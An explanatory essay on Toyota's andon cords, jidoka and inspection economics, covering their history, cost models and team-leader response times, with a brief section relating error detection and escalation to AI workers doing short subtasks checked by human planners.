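# Andon cords, jidoka and kaizen: how line workers find and correct problems, and what AI workers would need

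## What the practices are and what they replaced

The Toyota Production System is the manufacturing method that the Japanese carmaker Toyota developed from the late 1940s onward and other manufacturers later copied. Much of it concerns what happens when something goes wrong. Under *jidoka*, engineers design machines and jobs so that a problem shows up where it occurs and work stops before anyone passes the defect on. An *andon* is a light or board that shows where someone needs help. A worker can trigger it with a cord or button, or a machine can trigger it automatically. The word originally meant a paper and bamboo lamp, according to Toyota UK. *Kaizen* is the practice of continually making small changes to the work process, many of them proposed by the people who do the work.

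A story about one faulty part shows how this differs from the older way of making cars. Michikazu Tanaka, a former Daihatsu executive, told it in a talk published in Shimokawa and Fujimoto's *The Birth of Lean* (2009). Taiichi Ohno, the Toyota executive behind most of the system, was visiting Daihatsu, a smaller carmaker, when the assembly line stopped. Someone had attached a part, then checked it and found it faulty, and the workers were replacing it. Ohno was scornful, because checking the part before attaching it would have taken no longer. The workers had caught the fault late by his standard, but they had caught it themselves, and the box the part came from was presumably close at hand.

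In a factory that relies on final inspection, the worker attaches the same part because that is his job, and later stations cover it with trim. An inspector may eventually find the fault and send the car to a repair area, where somebody has to take the trim off again. If the whole box was bad, the cars behind have the same fault. The caption to the Detroit Public Library's photograph *Workers on assembly line at Rouge River Plant, Ford Motor Company* gives a rate of one finished car every 40 seconds. At that rate, a fault that takes ten minutes to reach an inspector is already in fifteen more cars. The inspector also has to work out which of the stations out of his sight the fault came from.

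The business historian Michael Cusumano, in *Manufacturing Innovation*, traces the older arrangement to Adam Smith and above all to Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". Managers analysed a process, froze it, cut it into small pieces and assigned each worker a piece. Specialised machines made long runs of identical parts to a master schedule, and buffer stocks kept everyone busy when one machine broke down. Companies could not afford enough inspectors to check every part in such huge lots, so they tested a few parts from each lot and accepted the lot if the sample met an "acceptable quality level", knowing that some bad parts would get through at every stage. This is *downstream inspection*, which means checking goods after the step that could have caused the defect. Some of it happened before the end of the line. The Ford caption, which reads like publicity,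 claims more than a thousand separate inspections before a car was finished.

Cusumano considers the American method very effective for making a few models in enormous numbers, which Toyota was in no position to do. In 1950 the entire Japanese industry made 31,597 cars and trucks, little more than one day's American output, and Toyota had just lost heavily on unsold stock. In 1949 Ohno asked production workers to inspect their own work, which improved quality and reduced the number of people who only inspected. Eiji Toyoda, Ohno's main backer in the company, told his staff that the ambition was "making products so well that testing will not be necessary", according to Weber, an editor at *Assembly* magazine.

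### Jidoka and just-in-time

Toyota describes its system as resting on two pillars, jidoka and just-in-time. It loosely translates jidoka as "automation with a human touch". To write the word, Toyota replaced one character in the ordinary Japanese word for automation with a similar one that includes the sign for a person. A machine that detects trouble stops itself, and where work is done by hand, the worker stops the line. Toyota says this keeps defects from being passed on and saves labour, because nobody has to watch a machine that will stop on its own. Toyota also insists that people must do the job by hand and improve it until anyone could do it before engineers build the job, and the detection of trouble, into a machine.

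Just-in-time means making only what the next process needs, when it needs it and in the right amount. Kiichiro Toyoda, who founded the car company, tried an early form at the Koromo plant, which opened in 1938. According to Toyota's *Construction of the Automotive Department Assembly Plant and Koromo Plant*, an office gave the machining shop only the raw castings and forgings for that day's cars, and each shop shut down its line once it had made the day's number. In 1948 Ohno went further by having each worker in the engine machining shop fetch what he needed from the previous station, so that no station could send parts on before the next one was ready for them.

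When stocks between stations are low, a stoppage at one station affects the next at once. Suppose each station finishes one car body a minute and three bodies wait between two stations. The earlier station can stop for up to three minutes before the later one runs out of work, so a two-minute stoppage affects nobody else. The stock also delays the discovery of defects, because a bad body joins the back of the queue and the earlier station makes about three more before anyone at the later station handles it. Without the three waiting bodies, any stop at the earlier station immediately halts the later one, and a bad body reaches the next worker within a minute.

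Tanaka saw this happen at Daihatsu. Ohno ordered the plant to cut the stock between two processes from three pieces to one, and the share of time the line was running fell sharply, because the three pieces had been absorbing everyone's delays. Ohno intended this. He told the managers that the aim was to expose problems, and that they should remove more stock if problems stopped appearing. Just-in-time therefore works poorly on its own, because a plant with thin stocks and nobody to deal with the problems they expose will stop often.

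### From the loom to the andon

Toyota traces jidoka to a power loom built by Sakichi Toyoda, Kiichiro's father. A device stopped the loom when the weft, the thread that the shuttle carries across the cloth, broke or ran out. Without the device, a loom with a broken thread would keep running and produce damaged cloth. The company's main account dates the loom to 1896, while Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka* dates its completion to 1897. By 1905 Toyoda's looms also stopped when a warp thread (one running the length of the cloth) broke, and according to the instruction manual, one operator could now run several looms. The Type G loom of 1924 could change its shuttle without stopping.

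Ohno carried the idea into car making. As an engineer at Toyoda Boshoku, the group's textile company, he had seen one worker tend up to 20 automatic looms. According to Toyota's *Modernization of Facilities*, he thought it wasteful that a machinist at Koromo tended only one machine. From 1949 the plant looked into changing this, and its engineers fitted machine tools with simple cams that fed the work in and small switches that shut the machine off. These are the company's own accounts, and tracing its methods to a founder's loom flatters it, but Ohno's career fits this part of the story. The same history credits the automatic feeding and shut-off devices to observations made in the United States, so the devices had American origins even if the idea came from weaving.

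Ford had a stop cord well before Toyota did. *Stop ropes and Andons at Ford's River Rouge Plant in 1931* (Baudin, 2013) quotes at length from Edwin Norwood's book *Ford: Men and Methods*. At River Rouge, Ford's plant in Dearborn, near Detroit, a worker could stop his conveyor by throwing a switch or pulling an overhead cord. A bell rang in a glass-walled control room, and a green light showed where the trouble was. If the line gave the all-clear within two minutes, the operator sounded a siren and restarted the conveyor; otherwise, a mechanic went to look. Either way, the operator recorded where the stop happened and how long it lasted. Norwood adds that any workman was free to stop the line and that Ford expected him to.

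In Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?*, Mark Graban treats the Ford arrangement as an andon in all but name. That seems right about the hardware, but the purpose looks different. The passages that Baudin quotes list accidents, materials arriving too fast and hitches in the flow as reasons to pull the cord, but don't mention defective parts. They describe a way to protect the worker and restart the conveyor, which is much less than jidoka.

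For Toyota's own first andon, Lean Blog relies on Takehiko Harada's book *Management Lessons from Taiichi Ohno*. Harada places it on an engine machining line at the Honsha plant, the name that Koromo took in 1960. He describes a call button and no cord: a worker who expected to run late pressed it and a yellow light came on, and if the team had not recovered by a set point the light turned red and the line stopped. (An arrangement that lets the line run on to a set point in this way is a *fixed-position stop*.)

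The date of the first andon is uncertain. The usual answer is 1957, from a timeline by Art Smalley that cites Cusumano. But Cusumano's chronology in *Manufacturing Innovation* lists indicator lights on the engine lines in 1950, buttons that let assembly workers stop the line in 1955, and lights on all production lines in 1957. On that reading, the first andon probably dates from 1950, and 1957 is when the lights spread beyond the machining shop. Harada gives no year, so his yellow and red lights could be the 1950 installation or a later version of it.

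Lean Blog concludes that Ford's influence on Toyota's cord is plausible but unproven, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Eiji Toyoda visited Ford's American operations in 1950, including River Rouge. Another executive, Shoichi Saito, trained at the plant later that year and helped bring home an employee suggestion scheme modelled on Ford's. John Shook, an American writer on Toyota's methods, reportedly saw a copy of Norwood's book in a Toyota library. Nobody has shown when Toyota acquired the book, who read it, or whether Ford still used the cords when the visitors came. If Cusumano's dates are right, the case for Ford's influence is stronger for the stop buttons of 1955 than for the lights of 1950. The lights went up in the same year as the visits, which left little time for copying, while the buttons came years later and do more of what Ford's cord did. There is also slight evidence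 against Ford's influence. Toyota openly credits American sources for the suggestion scheme and the shut-off devices, and Ohno did the same for his pull system, which he had read about in a newspaper article on American aircraft plants and supermarkets. Toyota might have credited Ford for the cord too if anyone there had remembered copying it.

The later spread is better documented, though mostly from Toyota's side. Cusumano based his chronology on Ohno's book, a 1983 interview with Ohno and a company history. Toyota added foolproofing devices to its machine tools in 1962 and began teaching the system to affiliates, including Daihatsu, in the late 1960s. Output per worker tripled between 1955 and 1957, as the stop buttons and lights were spreading, but the andon should not be credited with that increase because Toyota also synchronised its body and assembly shops, mixed models on one line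 and tightened its control of parts deliveries in the same few years.

### The terms and the channels

Workers can report a problem only if they know how the job should go. *Standard work* is the written sequence, timing and expected result of a job. *Takt time* is the time allowed for each unit at each station, set by customer demand. A plant that works 450 minutes a day and has orders for 300 cars a day has a takt time of 90 seconds. An *abnormality* is any departure from standard work, including delays, missing parts and machine faults as well as defects.

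Ohno once taught the point harshly at Daihatsu. He pointed to a man on the body line and asked whether the man was ahead or behind in his work. Tanaka admitted that he did not know. The foreman answered confidently, and Ohno said he was lying, since nobody standing there could have told. The workers had no common starting line, so "behind" had no meaning. The plant then installed a musical signal to mark the pace. It later divided each cycle into five parts and added lamps that finally let a passer-by see an abnormality: yellow at four-fifths of the cycle, blue on completion and red at any process running late.

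The *team leader* answers andon calls for a small group of workers and has no regular station. Lean Blog (2012) reports from a visit to a Toyota plant that there was about one team leader for every eight workers and that the leader arrived within seconds.

Between the first sign of trouble and a better process lie five separate channels, and a factory can have some of them without the rest:

- Detecting. A worker or a machine notices an abnormality at the station where it occurs.
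- Calling, which makes the abnormality known to someone who can help and, if need be, stops the work.
- Answering. The team leader comes and applies *containment*, the immediate fix that keeps a known defect from travelling further.
- Finding the cause. Containment leaves it in place, so the same trouble can return an hour later.
- Changing the process. A *countermeasure* is a change meant to keep the problem from recurring, and it usually ends up in the standard work. Most of kaizen happens here.

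Sakichi Toyoda's loom could detect a broken thread and stop, but the weaver had to do the rest. In 1931, Ford had a system for calling for help and getting a response, and its operators kept a record that someone might have used to find the causes of problems.

The same channels matter when AI systems do the work. A *planner*, in this case a human, divides a job into subtasks and sets the standard for each. An *AI worker* is an AI system that receives one bounded subtask from the planner, has to meet the standard for that subtask alone, and keeps no memory of it afterwards. *Escalation* is an AI worker's decision to stop and pass a problem to a human instead of acting on its own answer. The subtasks could be much longer. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) on models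 that can finish, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person many hours. The planner keeps subtasks short for the sake of oversight, because a person can check a small result against a stated standard before anything else depends on it. On its own, this arrangement is close to the one Cusumano found in the American plants, where one party divided the work, another carried out its piece, and the checking came later. The AI worker is worse placed than the line worker there in at least one respect, because the line worker could remember a defect from the day before.

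## Detecting a defect at the station that made it

An abnormality is hard to notice in a job that goes differently every time. Suppose a worker fastens a bracket with four bolts, and the job takes anywhere from 20 to 45 seconds because the bolts sit in a bin behind him and some of the holes don't line up. A 40-second cycle is within the usual range, so it doesn't indicate a new problem. If the plant moves the bin and corrects the holes, and the job then takes 22 to 25 seconds whoever does it, a 40-second cycle probably means something has gone wrong.

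Toyota puts the steps of jidoka in that order. People first do the work by hand until it goes smoothly and correctly. They remove waste (*muda*), inconsistency (*mura*) and unreasonable demands (*muri*) until anyone could do the job. Then they decide what counts as an abnormality. Engineers build the work and the detection into a machine only after that. Writing the standard belongs just before deciding what counts as an abnormality, since an abnormality is a departure from the standard.

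For the bracket, the standard might be four bolts in a given order, each tightened to within a stated range, in 25 seconds. The plant could then treat a missing bolt, a tightening outside the range, or a cycle longer than 30 seconds as abnormal. Engineers can now give the worker a wrench that counts and measures the tightenings and holds the bracket in place until all four are right. If they had introduced it at the start, when the holes didn't line up, it would have held up the job all day, and somebody would soon have found a way to switch it off.

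### Kinds of check

In *TPS and Jidoka*, Smalley interviews Tomo Harada, who spent 35 years at Toyota and helped start its Kamigo engine plant. (He is not the Takehiko Harada who described the first andon.) Many of Tomo Harada's examples are machines that stop themselves, as the Toyoda loom did. One grinder measures a crankshaft's journals (the surfaces that turn in the bearings) while it grinds them. If a journal comes out too large or too small, the machine stops at once and signals a fault. On other machines, a sensor checks after each hole whether the drill has broken.

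A *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing device, guards against one specific human mistake. Harada describes an engine line that might use six types of alternator. A small lamp lights at the bin that holds the right one for the next engine, and a light curtain across the bin detects the worker's hand. If the worker doesn't take the right part, the line stops. Devices like this are usually designed by studying past mistakes, so they do little to prevent new ones.

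Workers can also check their own work, as Ohno wanted at Daihatsu. Self-checking is quick, and the worker who finds a fault can fix it immediately. But people tend to repeat their own misjudgements. A worker who mistakes a half-seated connector for a fully seated one will probably make the same mistake when he looks again.

The next worker doesn't share that belief. If her standard work begins with a tug on the connector before she fits the cover over it, she will find the loose one a cycle later, as long as no stock is waiting between the two stations. The tug takes her a second or two on every car, so a plant can add only a few such checks before they use up the cycle time.

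Shigeo Shingo, the industrial engineer who made poka-yoke widely known, classified inspections by what they are for. His book *Zero Quality Control* (1986) distinguishes three purposes:

- *Judgment inspection* sorts good units from bad ones. An inspector at the end of the line who sends bad cars to the repair area is doing this, and the process that made them carries on as before.
- *Informative inspection* sends the result back to the station that did the work, so that someone can correct the process. Self-checks and checks by the next worker both belong here, and so does the broken-drill sensor.
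- *Source inspection* looks for the conditions that would cause a defect, before there is one.

Harada gives an example of source inspection. Some machine tools have air pads in the surfaces that position the workpiece, and if the part isn't sitting correctly, the machine won't start its cycle, so no bad part is made. He also lists conditions that are much harder to monitor, such as the sharpness of a cutting tool, the load on a lathe's bearings and the concentration of the liquid that cools hardened steel. Someone has to know which of these matter and how far each can drift before the parts go bad. Harada thinks this takes a very high level of understanding of the machine, and he knows of no set method for it. He would start where most of the defects come from, ask why they occur, and try to build the detection in there.

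### What a late discovery costs

Suppose a drill on a line that makes 60 cars an hour starts to cut every hole off-centre. If an inspector finds the fault five hours downstream, 300 cars already have it, and repairing them at $40 each costs $12,000. If the next worker finds it, only one or two cars need repair, which costs $40 or $80.

An inspector who finds a defect later also has less information about its cause. Harada says that even day-old quality reports often arrive too late for anyone to work out what caused a defect, because the evidence has gone. By then the drill may have a new bit, and the worker who heard it squeal may be on another shift.

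This multiplication applies only to faults that persist. Kim (2005), in *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, distinguishes these from what he calls Bernoulli failures, in which each part is good or bad independently of the others. Suppose one raw casting in 200 has a hidden flaw. Five hours of production will contain one or two flawed castings, however soon anyone finds the first. Finding them early still saves money, because the plant does no further work on parts it will scrap. But stopping the machine achieves nothing, because the machine has not changed and the next casting is as likely to be sound as the last one was.

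### When a check pays for itself

Checks cost money too. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who wrote about quality, gave a rule for deciding when a check is worth its cost, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets it out with his examples. Let *p* be the fraction of units that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of checking one unit, *k*₂ the cost of repairing the damage when one defect escapes, and *k* the cost of a replacement part. The average cost per unit is then:

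- *k*₁ + *pk* if the plant checks every unit
- *p*(*k*₂ + *k*) if it checks none

The term *pk* appears in both and cancels. Checking everything is therefore cheaper when *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂. If a check costs $0.50 and an escaped defect costs $40, the break-even rate is 0.50/40, or 1.25%. On 10,000 units, checking costs $5,000. It would prevent $4,000 in losses from escaped defects at a defect rate of 1%, and $8,000 at 2%.

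People call this the all-or-none rule because checking only some of the units is never the cheapest choice. If the plant checks a fraction *s* of them, the average cost is *sk*₁ + (1 − *s*)*pk*₂ + *pk*. This is a straight line in *s*, so the cost is lowest at either *s* = 0 or *s* = 1.

One of Deming's cases was a television maker that spent $0.30 testing each integrated circuit, when a bad circuit cost $30 to fix in the finished set. Testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, so the company wasted nearly all of the 30 cents per circuit, or almost $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In another case, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even error rate was 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions were wrong, so it made sense to check every one.

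The rule assumes a stable process, a reliable check and a final test that catches every defect before the product leaves, so *k*₂ is only the cost of repair inside the plant. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula unimpeachable but says the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess. Most of it is damage to the company's reputation, and it grows the further downstream the defect is found. A planner who sets *k*₂ to the repair cost alone will therefore check too little.

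Without a stable process, the case for all or none falls apart. Suppose that a tool breaks once in 100,000 units, that every unit afterwards is bad until someone stops the machine, and that the final test raises the alarm after 300 bad units. The average defect rate is 0.3%, well below the break-even rate of 1.25%, so under Deming's rule the plant should check nothing. The costs over 100,000 units come out differently:

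| Policy at the station | Cost of checks | Cost of escaped defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Check every unit | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Check every tenth unit | $5,000 | at most $360 | at most $5,360 |

Checking every tenth unit is the best choice because one discovery prevents hundreds of later defects. In Shingo's terms, the check is now informative, while Deming's formula counts only its value in sorting good units from bad. SPC for Excel similarly warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is under control.

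Sampling helps much less when the few bad parts in a delivery are scattered at random. Baudin gives the example of a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. A day's delivery of 1,000 parts then has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects, and inspecting 260 of them raises the chance only to 99.7%. He also explains why the "acceptable quality level" that the American plants relied on is misleading. It is the worst quality that a sampling plan will accept 95% of the time, but a plan with a level of 1% may still pass half the lots in which 10% of the parts are bad.

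An unreliable check moves the break-even rate. Suppose that the $0.50 check catches only 80% of defects, and that it also gives a false alarm on 1% of good units, each of which costs $10 to sort out. The check now costs about $0.60 a unit and saves 80% of $40, or $32, for each defective one. Break-even rises from 1.25% to about 1.9%. (A planner can use the same sum to decide when an AI worker should escalate.)

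When several stations in a row have imperfect checks, there may be no single break-even rate. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* proves that the best policy at a station usually has one range of conditions for inspecting and another for not inspecting, but not always. In the model of *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, a known and constant error rate could substantially change how many inspection stations a line needs and where they should go, whereas erratic performance by the inspectors made little difference. If that holds outside the model, it is more useful to measure how often a check is wrong on average than how much its accuracy varies.

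A plant can also make checks cheaper by installing a light curtain or a sensor, after which each check costs almost nothing. At one cent a check, the break-even rate drops from 1.25% to 0.025%, or one unit in 4,000. Checking every unit in the broken-tool example would then cost $1,000, less than any of the three policies in the table. Baudin recommends mistake-proofing devices and simple pass-or-fail gauges for the same reason. He says they may be less thorough than a proper inspection, but they apply to every part without adding labour or holding up the flow.

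### Where to inspect and how fast the news returns

Toyota's advocates claim that stopping at once for a defect improves quality and output together. Kim and Gershwin (2004), in *Quality and Quantity Modeling of a Production Line*, object that most of the argument rests on anecdote, and they set out to test it mathematically. A machine in their model has three states. It makes good parts, or it makes bad parts without anyone knowing, or it stands idle for repair. In the simplest version every part is bad once the machine has gone wrong, and the yield (the share of parts that are good) comes out as

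yield = *T* / (*T* + *D*)

where *T* is the average running time before a fault begins and *D* is the average running time before someone finds it and stops the machine.

Suppose the drill on the 60-an-hour line goes wrong about once in 40 running hours. If the plant takes five hours to find out, the yield is 40/45, or 89%. If it takes two minutes, the yield is 99.9%. The drill fails just as often in both cases, and the yield is higher only because the plant finds out sooner.

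According to Kim and Gershwin, inspecting at every operation would be ideal, but the expense usually leads factories to inspect at only a few stations. Stock between the machines then both helps and hurts, as it did at Daihatsu. A larger buffer delays the discovery of defects and lowers the yield, but it also raises the total number of parts made.

Kim finds that as the buffer grows, the output of good parts rises with some settings, falls with others, and with others again rises to a peak and then declines. Gershwin (2007), in *Quality and Quantity*, a set of MIT lectures, explains that much depends on which machine is faster. If the upstream machine is faster, it fills whatever space it has, and a bigger buffer just holds more bad parts when the alarm comes. If it is slower, the buffer stays nearly empty whatever its size, and the extra room does little harm. So a plant that cuts its stocks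 to improve quality may produce fewer good parts, at least until somebody removes the causes of the stoppages.

Gershwin also simulated a line of 15 identical machines with a buffer between each pair. He always put an inspection station after the last machine and tried all 16,384 possible placements of the others. With no inspection, the line made good parts at a rate of 0.10, and every arrangement he charts reached roughly 0.3 or better. Among those arrangements, placement mattered as much as the number of stations. The best arrangement of three stations beat the worst arrangement of seven, and the best arrangement of eight did almost as well as inspecting after all 15 machines. Gershwin warns that adding inspection carelessly can lower quality. I would not apply the exact counts to a real plant, where the machines differ and some faults cost far more than others, but the advice to spread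 a few stations carefully along the line before buying more seems sound.

In his thesis, Kim also compares stopping at the first defect with waiting for two in a row, assuming that even a healthy machine occasionally makes a bad part. With his base settings, stopping at the first defect gives more good output only if at least about 99.7% of the healthy machine's parts are good.

The drill shows why the figure has to be so high. It goes wrong once in 40 hours, or 2,400 cars. If it also spoils 1% of holes at random while working properly, it will produce about 24 one-off defects for every real fault, and a team that stops for every defect will find nothing wrong with the drill 24 times out of 25. If it spoils only one hole in 10,000, a bad hole means a real fault about four times out of five. This is also the best argument for Toyota's order of work, because a station has to be very stable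 before it makes sense to stop for a single defect.

Kim believes that Toyota's plants meet the condition. Citing a standard textbook on the system, he puts their yields above 99.99% and concludes that stopping at one defect is probably close to the best policy there. A factory with poorer processes might lose output by copying the policy. His result assumes that the inspection never makes a mistake, and he tested his formulas against computer simulations, not factory records. He also leaves out what workers learn from each stop, and he concedes that including it might make stopping at the first defect worthwhile under worse conditions too.

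### What no station can see

All these checks compare a station's work with that station's standard. If the standard is wrong, or if two correct parts interfere with each other, every station will pass its own work and the car will still be faulty.

Toyota's recalls of 2009 and 2010 are the obvious example. Quality Digest's *The Invisible Andon Cord* (2014) describes how the company recalled more than 10 million vehicles in three rounds after reports of sticking pedals and floor mats that could trap the accelerator. In August 2009 someone in a Lexus travelling at more than 100 miles an hour called the emergency services to report a stuck accelerator. The car crashed during the call, killing everyone in it.

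An assembly worker probably had no reason to pull the cord. If one worker laid the mat and another fitted the pedal as the standard required, neither had an abnormality to report. The danger was that the mat and pedal could come into contact once the car was on the road. A pedal that sticks only after wear also moves freely when a worker installs it. Quality Digest treats the affair as a question of responsibility before production, which seems right, since the people who chose the mat and designed the pedal could have tried them together.

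The affair also shows that an escaped defect can cost far more than its repair. In March 2014 Toyota agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the US Department of Justice, on top of $66 million in civil penalties, and it still faced lawsuits over deaths and injuries. But the settlement was for misleading consumers and the safety regulator, so much of the cost came from how the company handled the defects after they had escaped.

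Factories still test finished products, partly because some faults exist only in the whole product. Nobody can test whether a car's brakes, engine and wiring work together until all are installed. Station checks also miss defects, and a plant that never tested its finished cars would not know how many. Baudin (2012) complains that writers on lean production, the Western name for methods derived from Toyota's, ignore inspection and testing because they think these add no value, although factories still have to do them. A final test would probably not have caught the mats either, since a new car with its mat lying flat passes a short drive. Finding that fault required either a designer who pushed the mat out of place on purpose or reports from drivers.

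## Calling for help and stopping the line

On a line with a 60-second takt, a worker who notices an abnormality has less than a minute before the car leaves her station. Toyota handles this on its assembly lines with the fixed-position stop. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* quotes the April 1992 booklet in which the company set out the procedure.

### One call, second by second

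If a bolt turns without tightening halfway through the worker's 60 seconds, a call might go like this. The timings are illustrative.

- 0 seconds: She pulls the cord above her head. Her station's number lights up yellow on a large board over the line, and a tune plays. The line keeps moving.
- 5 seconds: The team leader has heard the tune, checked the board and walked over.
- 15 seconds: They have replaced the bolt. The leader pulls the cord again, which cancels the call, and the light goes back to green. Nobody else on the line has lost any time.
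- 30 seconds: If the bolt is still loose, the car reaches the fixed position, where her job on it should end. The light turns red and the line halts until they finish.

Gemba Academy, a training company, describes the tune in its account of Toyota's Kentucky plant. Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, as summarised in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*, describes the yellow and green lights and the second pull. Liker and Meier put the time between the pull and the stop at perhaps 5 to 30 seconds. Most calls end without a stop.

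A pull on the andon cord can stop only one segment of the line, and small stocks of cars keep the neighbouring segments running for a while. Many popular accounts say that any worker can halt the entire factory with one pull, and Toyota has encouraged this belief. According to Toyota UK's *Andon*, the alert "automatically halts production". When a reader pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant had described andon as an alert and not a line stop, Toyota UK replied that both were essentially correct, because the line does stop if the leader runs out of time.

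The line also halts if the team leader never turns up, because someone has to act to keep it running. Ford chose the opposite default, according to a former employee who commented on Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons* (2014). From 2009 its workers had a white button to call the team leader and a red one to stop the line if the leader couldn't solve the problem. Mark Graban, who runs the blog, replied that a separate stop button would seem to discourage stopping. He is probably right. If a Ford team leader came late, the faulty car moved on to the next station unless someone decided to press the red button.

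Toyota's system still gives the worker less power than popular accounts suggest. A worker can trigger a stop, but the team leader can cancel it, and the mechanism doesn't require the leader to fix the fault first. *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, Flinchbaugh's teaching case for MIT, even describes the leader as the one who decides whether the line stops.

### Stopping at once or at the fixed position

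The delay gives the leader time to help and lets every worker on the line finish the current job before the line halts. If the line stopped 20 seconds earlier, somebody ten stations away might have tightened only two of four bolts, and after the restart he might think the job was done. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* gives this risk of incorrect assembly as the reason for not stopping the line at any point. Miller makes the same argument in *Fixed Position Stop System* about workers who go on a break halfway through a job. He also expects people to call more readily, and about smaller problems, when a call doesn't halt everyone else. That is plausible, though he has no counts to support it.

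Waiting for the end of the cycle does little harm to quality, because the car is still at the station where the worker found the fault and she has not started on the next one. A machine tool should still stop immediately, because its next stroke may ruin the part, and the line should too when someone is in danger, as Miller says. A Lean Blog reader who seems to know Toyota's plants well mentions a separate control for immediate stops, which workers use, for example, when equipment can't travel as far as the fixed position.

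### Cord or button

In 2013 Toyota replaced the cords at its Tsutsumi plant with yellow buttons at waist height, which it had first used at a subsidiary's plant in Miyagi. The Lean Thinker's *Oh No! Toyota is “Cutting the andon cord!”* (2014), which quotes the original *Automotive News* report, treats the change as an ordinary improvement, though some people took it as a retreat from andon. It explains that the ropes were in the way when Toyota wanted to rearrange the line. The buttons are wireless, so they are easy to move, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Swaps Factory “Andon Cord” for Wireless Buttons*.

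The cord's one real advantage over a button is that a worker can pull it from anywhere along the line. Baudin (2014), in *Toyota Cutting the Fabled Andon Cord, Symbol of Toyota Way*, compares it to the stop cord on a bus. If a worker takes four seconds to get to a button, the team leader has four seconds less to solve the problem. But a button shows more exactly where the problem is. When Graban visited a Toyota plant in Japan in November 2014, he found buttons on the rolling tool carts in some areas and cords in final assembly, and a leader came almost at once to either. The choice seems minor as long as the worker can reach the signal throughout her job.

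### How much output the stops cost

An illustrative line has 60 stations and a 60-second takt. The worker at each station calls for help once in 100 cycles. For one call in twelve, the problem is still unsolved when the work reaches the fixed position, and the line stops for 30 seconds.

- Calls per cycle: 60 × 1/100 = 0.6
- Stops per cycle: 0.6 × 1/12 = 0.05
- Time lost per cycle: 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 seconds
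- Share of output lost: 1.5 / 61.5 = 2.4%

The line stops about once every 20 cars and makes 58.5 cars an hour instead of 60. If every call for help stopped it for 30 seconds, as in the popular version, the line would lose 18 seconds per cycle, or 23% of its output.

The result depends heavily on how soon the leader arrives. Suppose workers always call 30 seconds before the fixed position and a fix takes 10 seconds on average once the leader arrives. If fix times follow an exponential distribution, with most shorter than average and a few much longer, the chance that a fix is unfinished after *t* seconds is e^(−*t*/10). A leader who arrives after 5 seconds has 25 seconds left, so the chance of not finishing in time is e^(−2.5), or 8.2%, about one in twelve. A fix that overruns needs another 10 seconds on average, so the 30-second stop consists of 10 seconds to finish the fix and 20 to get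 everyone moving again.

| Leader arrives after | Calls unsolved at the fixed position | Stops per cycle | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 8% | 0.05 | 2.4% |
| 10 seconds | 14% | 0.08 | 3.9% |
| 15 seconds | 22% | 0.13 | 6.3% |
| 20 seconds | 37% | 0.22 | 9.9% |
| 30 seconds | 100% | 0.60 | 23% |

The workers have as many problems in the first row as in the last, but every ten seconds of delay multiplies the number of stops by about 2.7, until the leader arrives too late to prevent any of them. The table counts each unsolved call as a separate stop. Two unsolved calls in the same cycle would really share one stop, and allowing for this lowers the loss in the last row to about 19%.

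More problems also mean more stops, but only in proportion. If each station called twice as often and the leader still arrived in 5 seconds, the loss would rise from 2.4% to 4.8%. More calls can also slow the response, because a leader with many calls will be late for some of them. Liker and Meier therefore advise against stop-the-line until the process is stable and there are people to answer. AllAboutLean, a website on lean production, reckons that a new Toyota line probably stops more than it runs in its first weeks, and that it takes a few months to reach normal efficiency.

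The illustrative line may stop less often than a real one. Flinchbaugh, working from Toyota data, assumes one stop for every 550 completed jobs. He may mean jobs at a single station, which would explain why the number of stations matters in his model. If so, Toyota's stations caused stops about twice as often as the stations in the illustration, which cause one stop per 1,200 jobs. At his rate, the 60-station line would lose about 5% of its output.

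### The team leader's job

Standard work for a line worker can list each step and its timing. A team leader doesn't know when or where the next problem will occur, so somebody at Toyota asked Ohno how to write standard work for team leaders. Lean Blog quotes Takehiko Harada's version of Ohno's answer: "When it flashes, go." The rule sets when the leader starts and what he does first, and leaves the rest to him.

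Spear (1999) writes in his *Harvard Business Review* article on Toyota that the helper must respond at once and solve the problem within the worker's cycle time, for example the 55 seconds it takes to install a front seat. If the helper takes longer, the delay is itself an abnormality, and people look for its cause, such as an unclear request or a helper with too much to do.

On the illustrative line, a leader with six stations gets 0.06 calls per cycle, or about one every 17 minutes. If he spends 15 seconds on each, including the walk there, calls take up 0.9 seconds of every 60, or 1.5% of his time. Even if he then spends 45 seconds walking back and noting what happened, the total is only 6%.

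Harada specifically warned against filling the leader's quiet periods by giving him a station of his own. He wanted leaders to spend that time investigating the causes of earlier calls. Giving the leader a station is a particularly bad idea on a line with a fixed-position stop. If his own job fills the whole cycle, he finishes it just as the line reaches the fixed position, so every call from his team would stop the line unless he abandoned his own car and made another station late.

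Accounts of Toyota's team sizes differ, perhaps partly because they cover different plants and years. AllAboutLean gives four or five workers per leader, Flinchbaugh gives six to ten, and Lean Blog gives about eight for the Takaoka plant. According to AllAboutLean, the leader is usually within fifty feet and takes perhaps 15 seconds to arrive, on lines where a car comes every one to two minutes. The illustrative line would lose 6% of its output if the leader took 15 seconds, but a two-minute cycle would give the leader more time.

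In many Western plants, AllAboutLean says, one person answers calls from 20 to 30 workers or more and also has paperwork and other duties. On the illustrative line with 30 stations, he would spend only 7.5% of his time going to calls and fixing problems, but he would often be far away or busy with something else when a call came. If he took 20 seconds to arrive, the line would lose 10% of its output.

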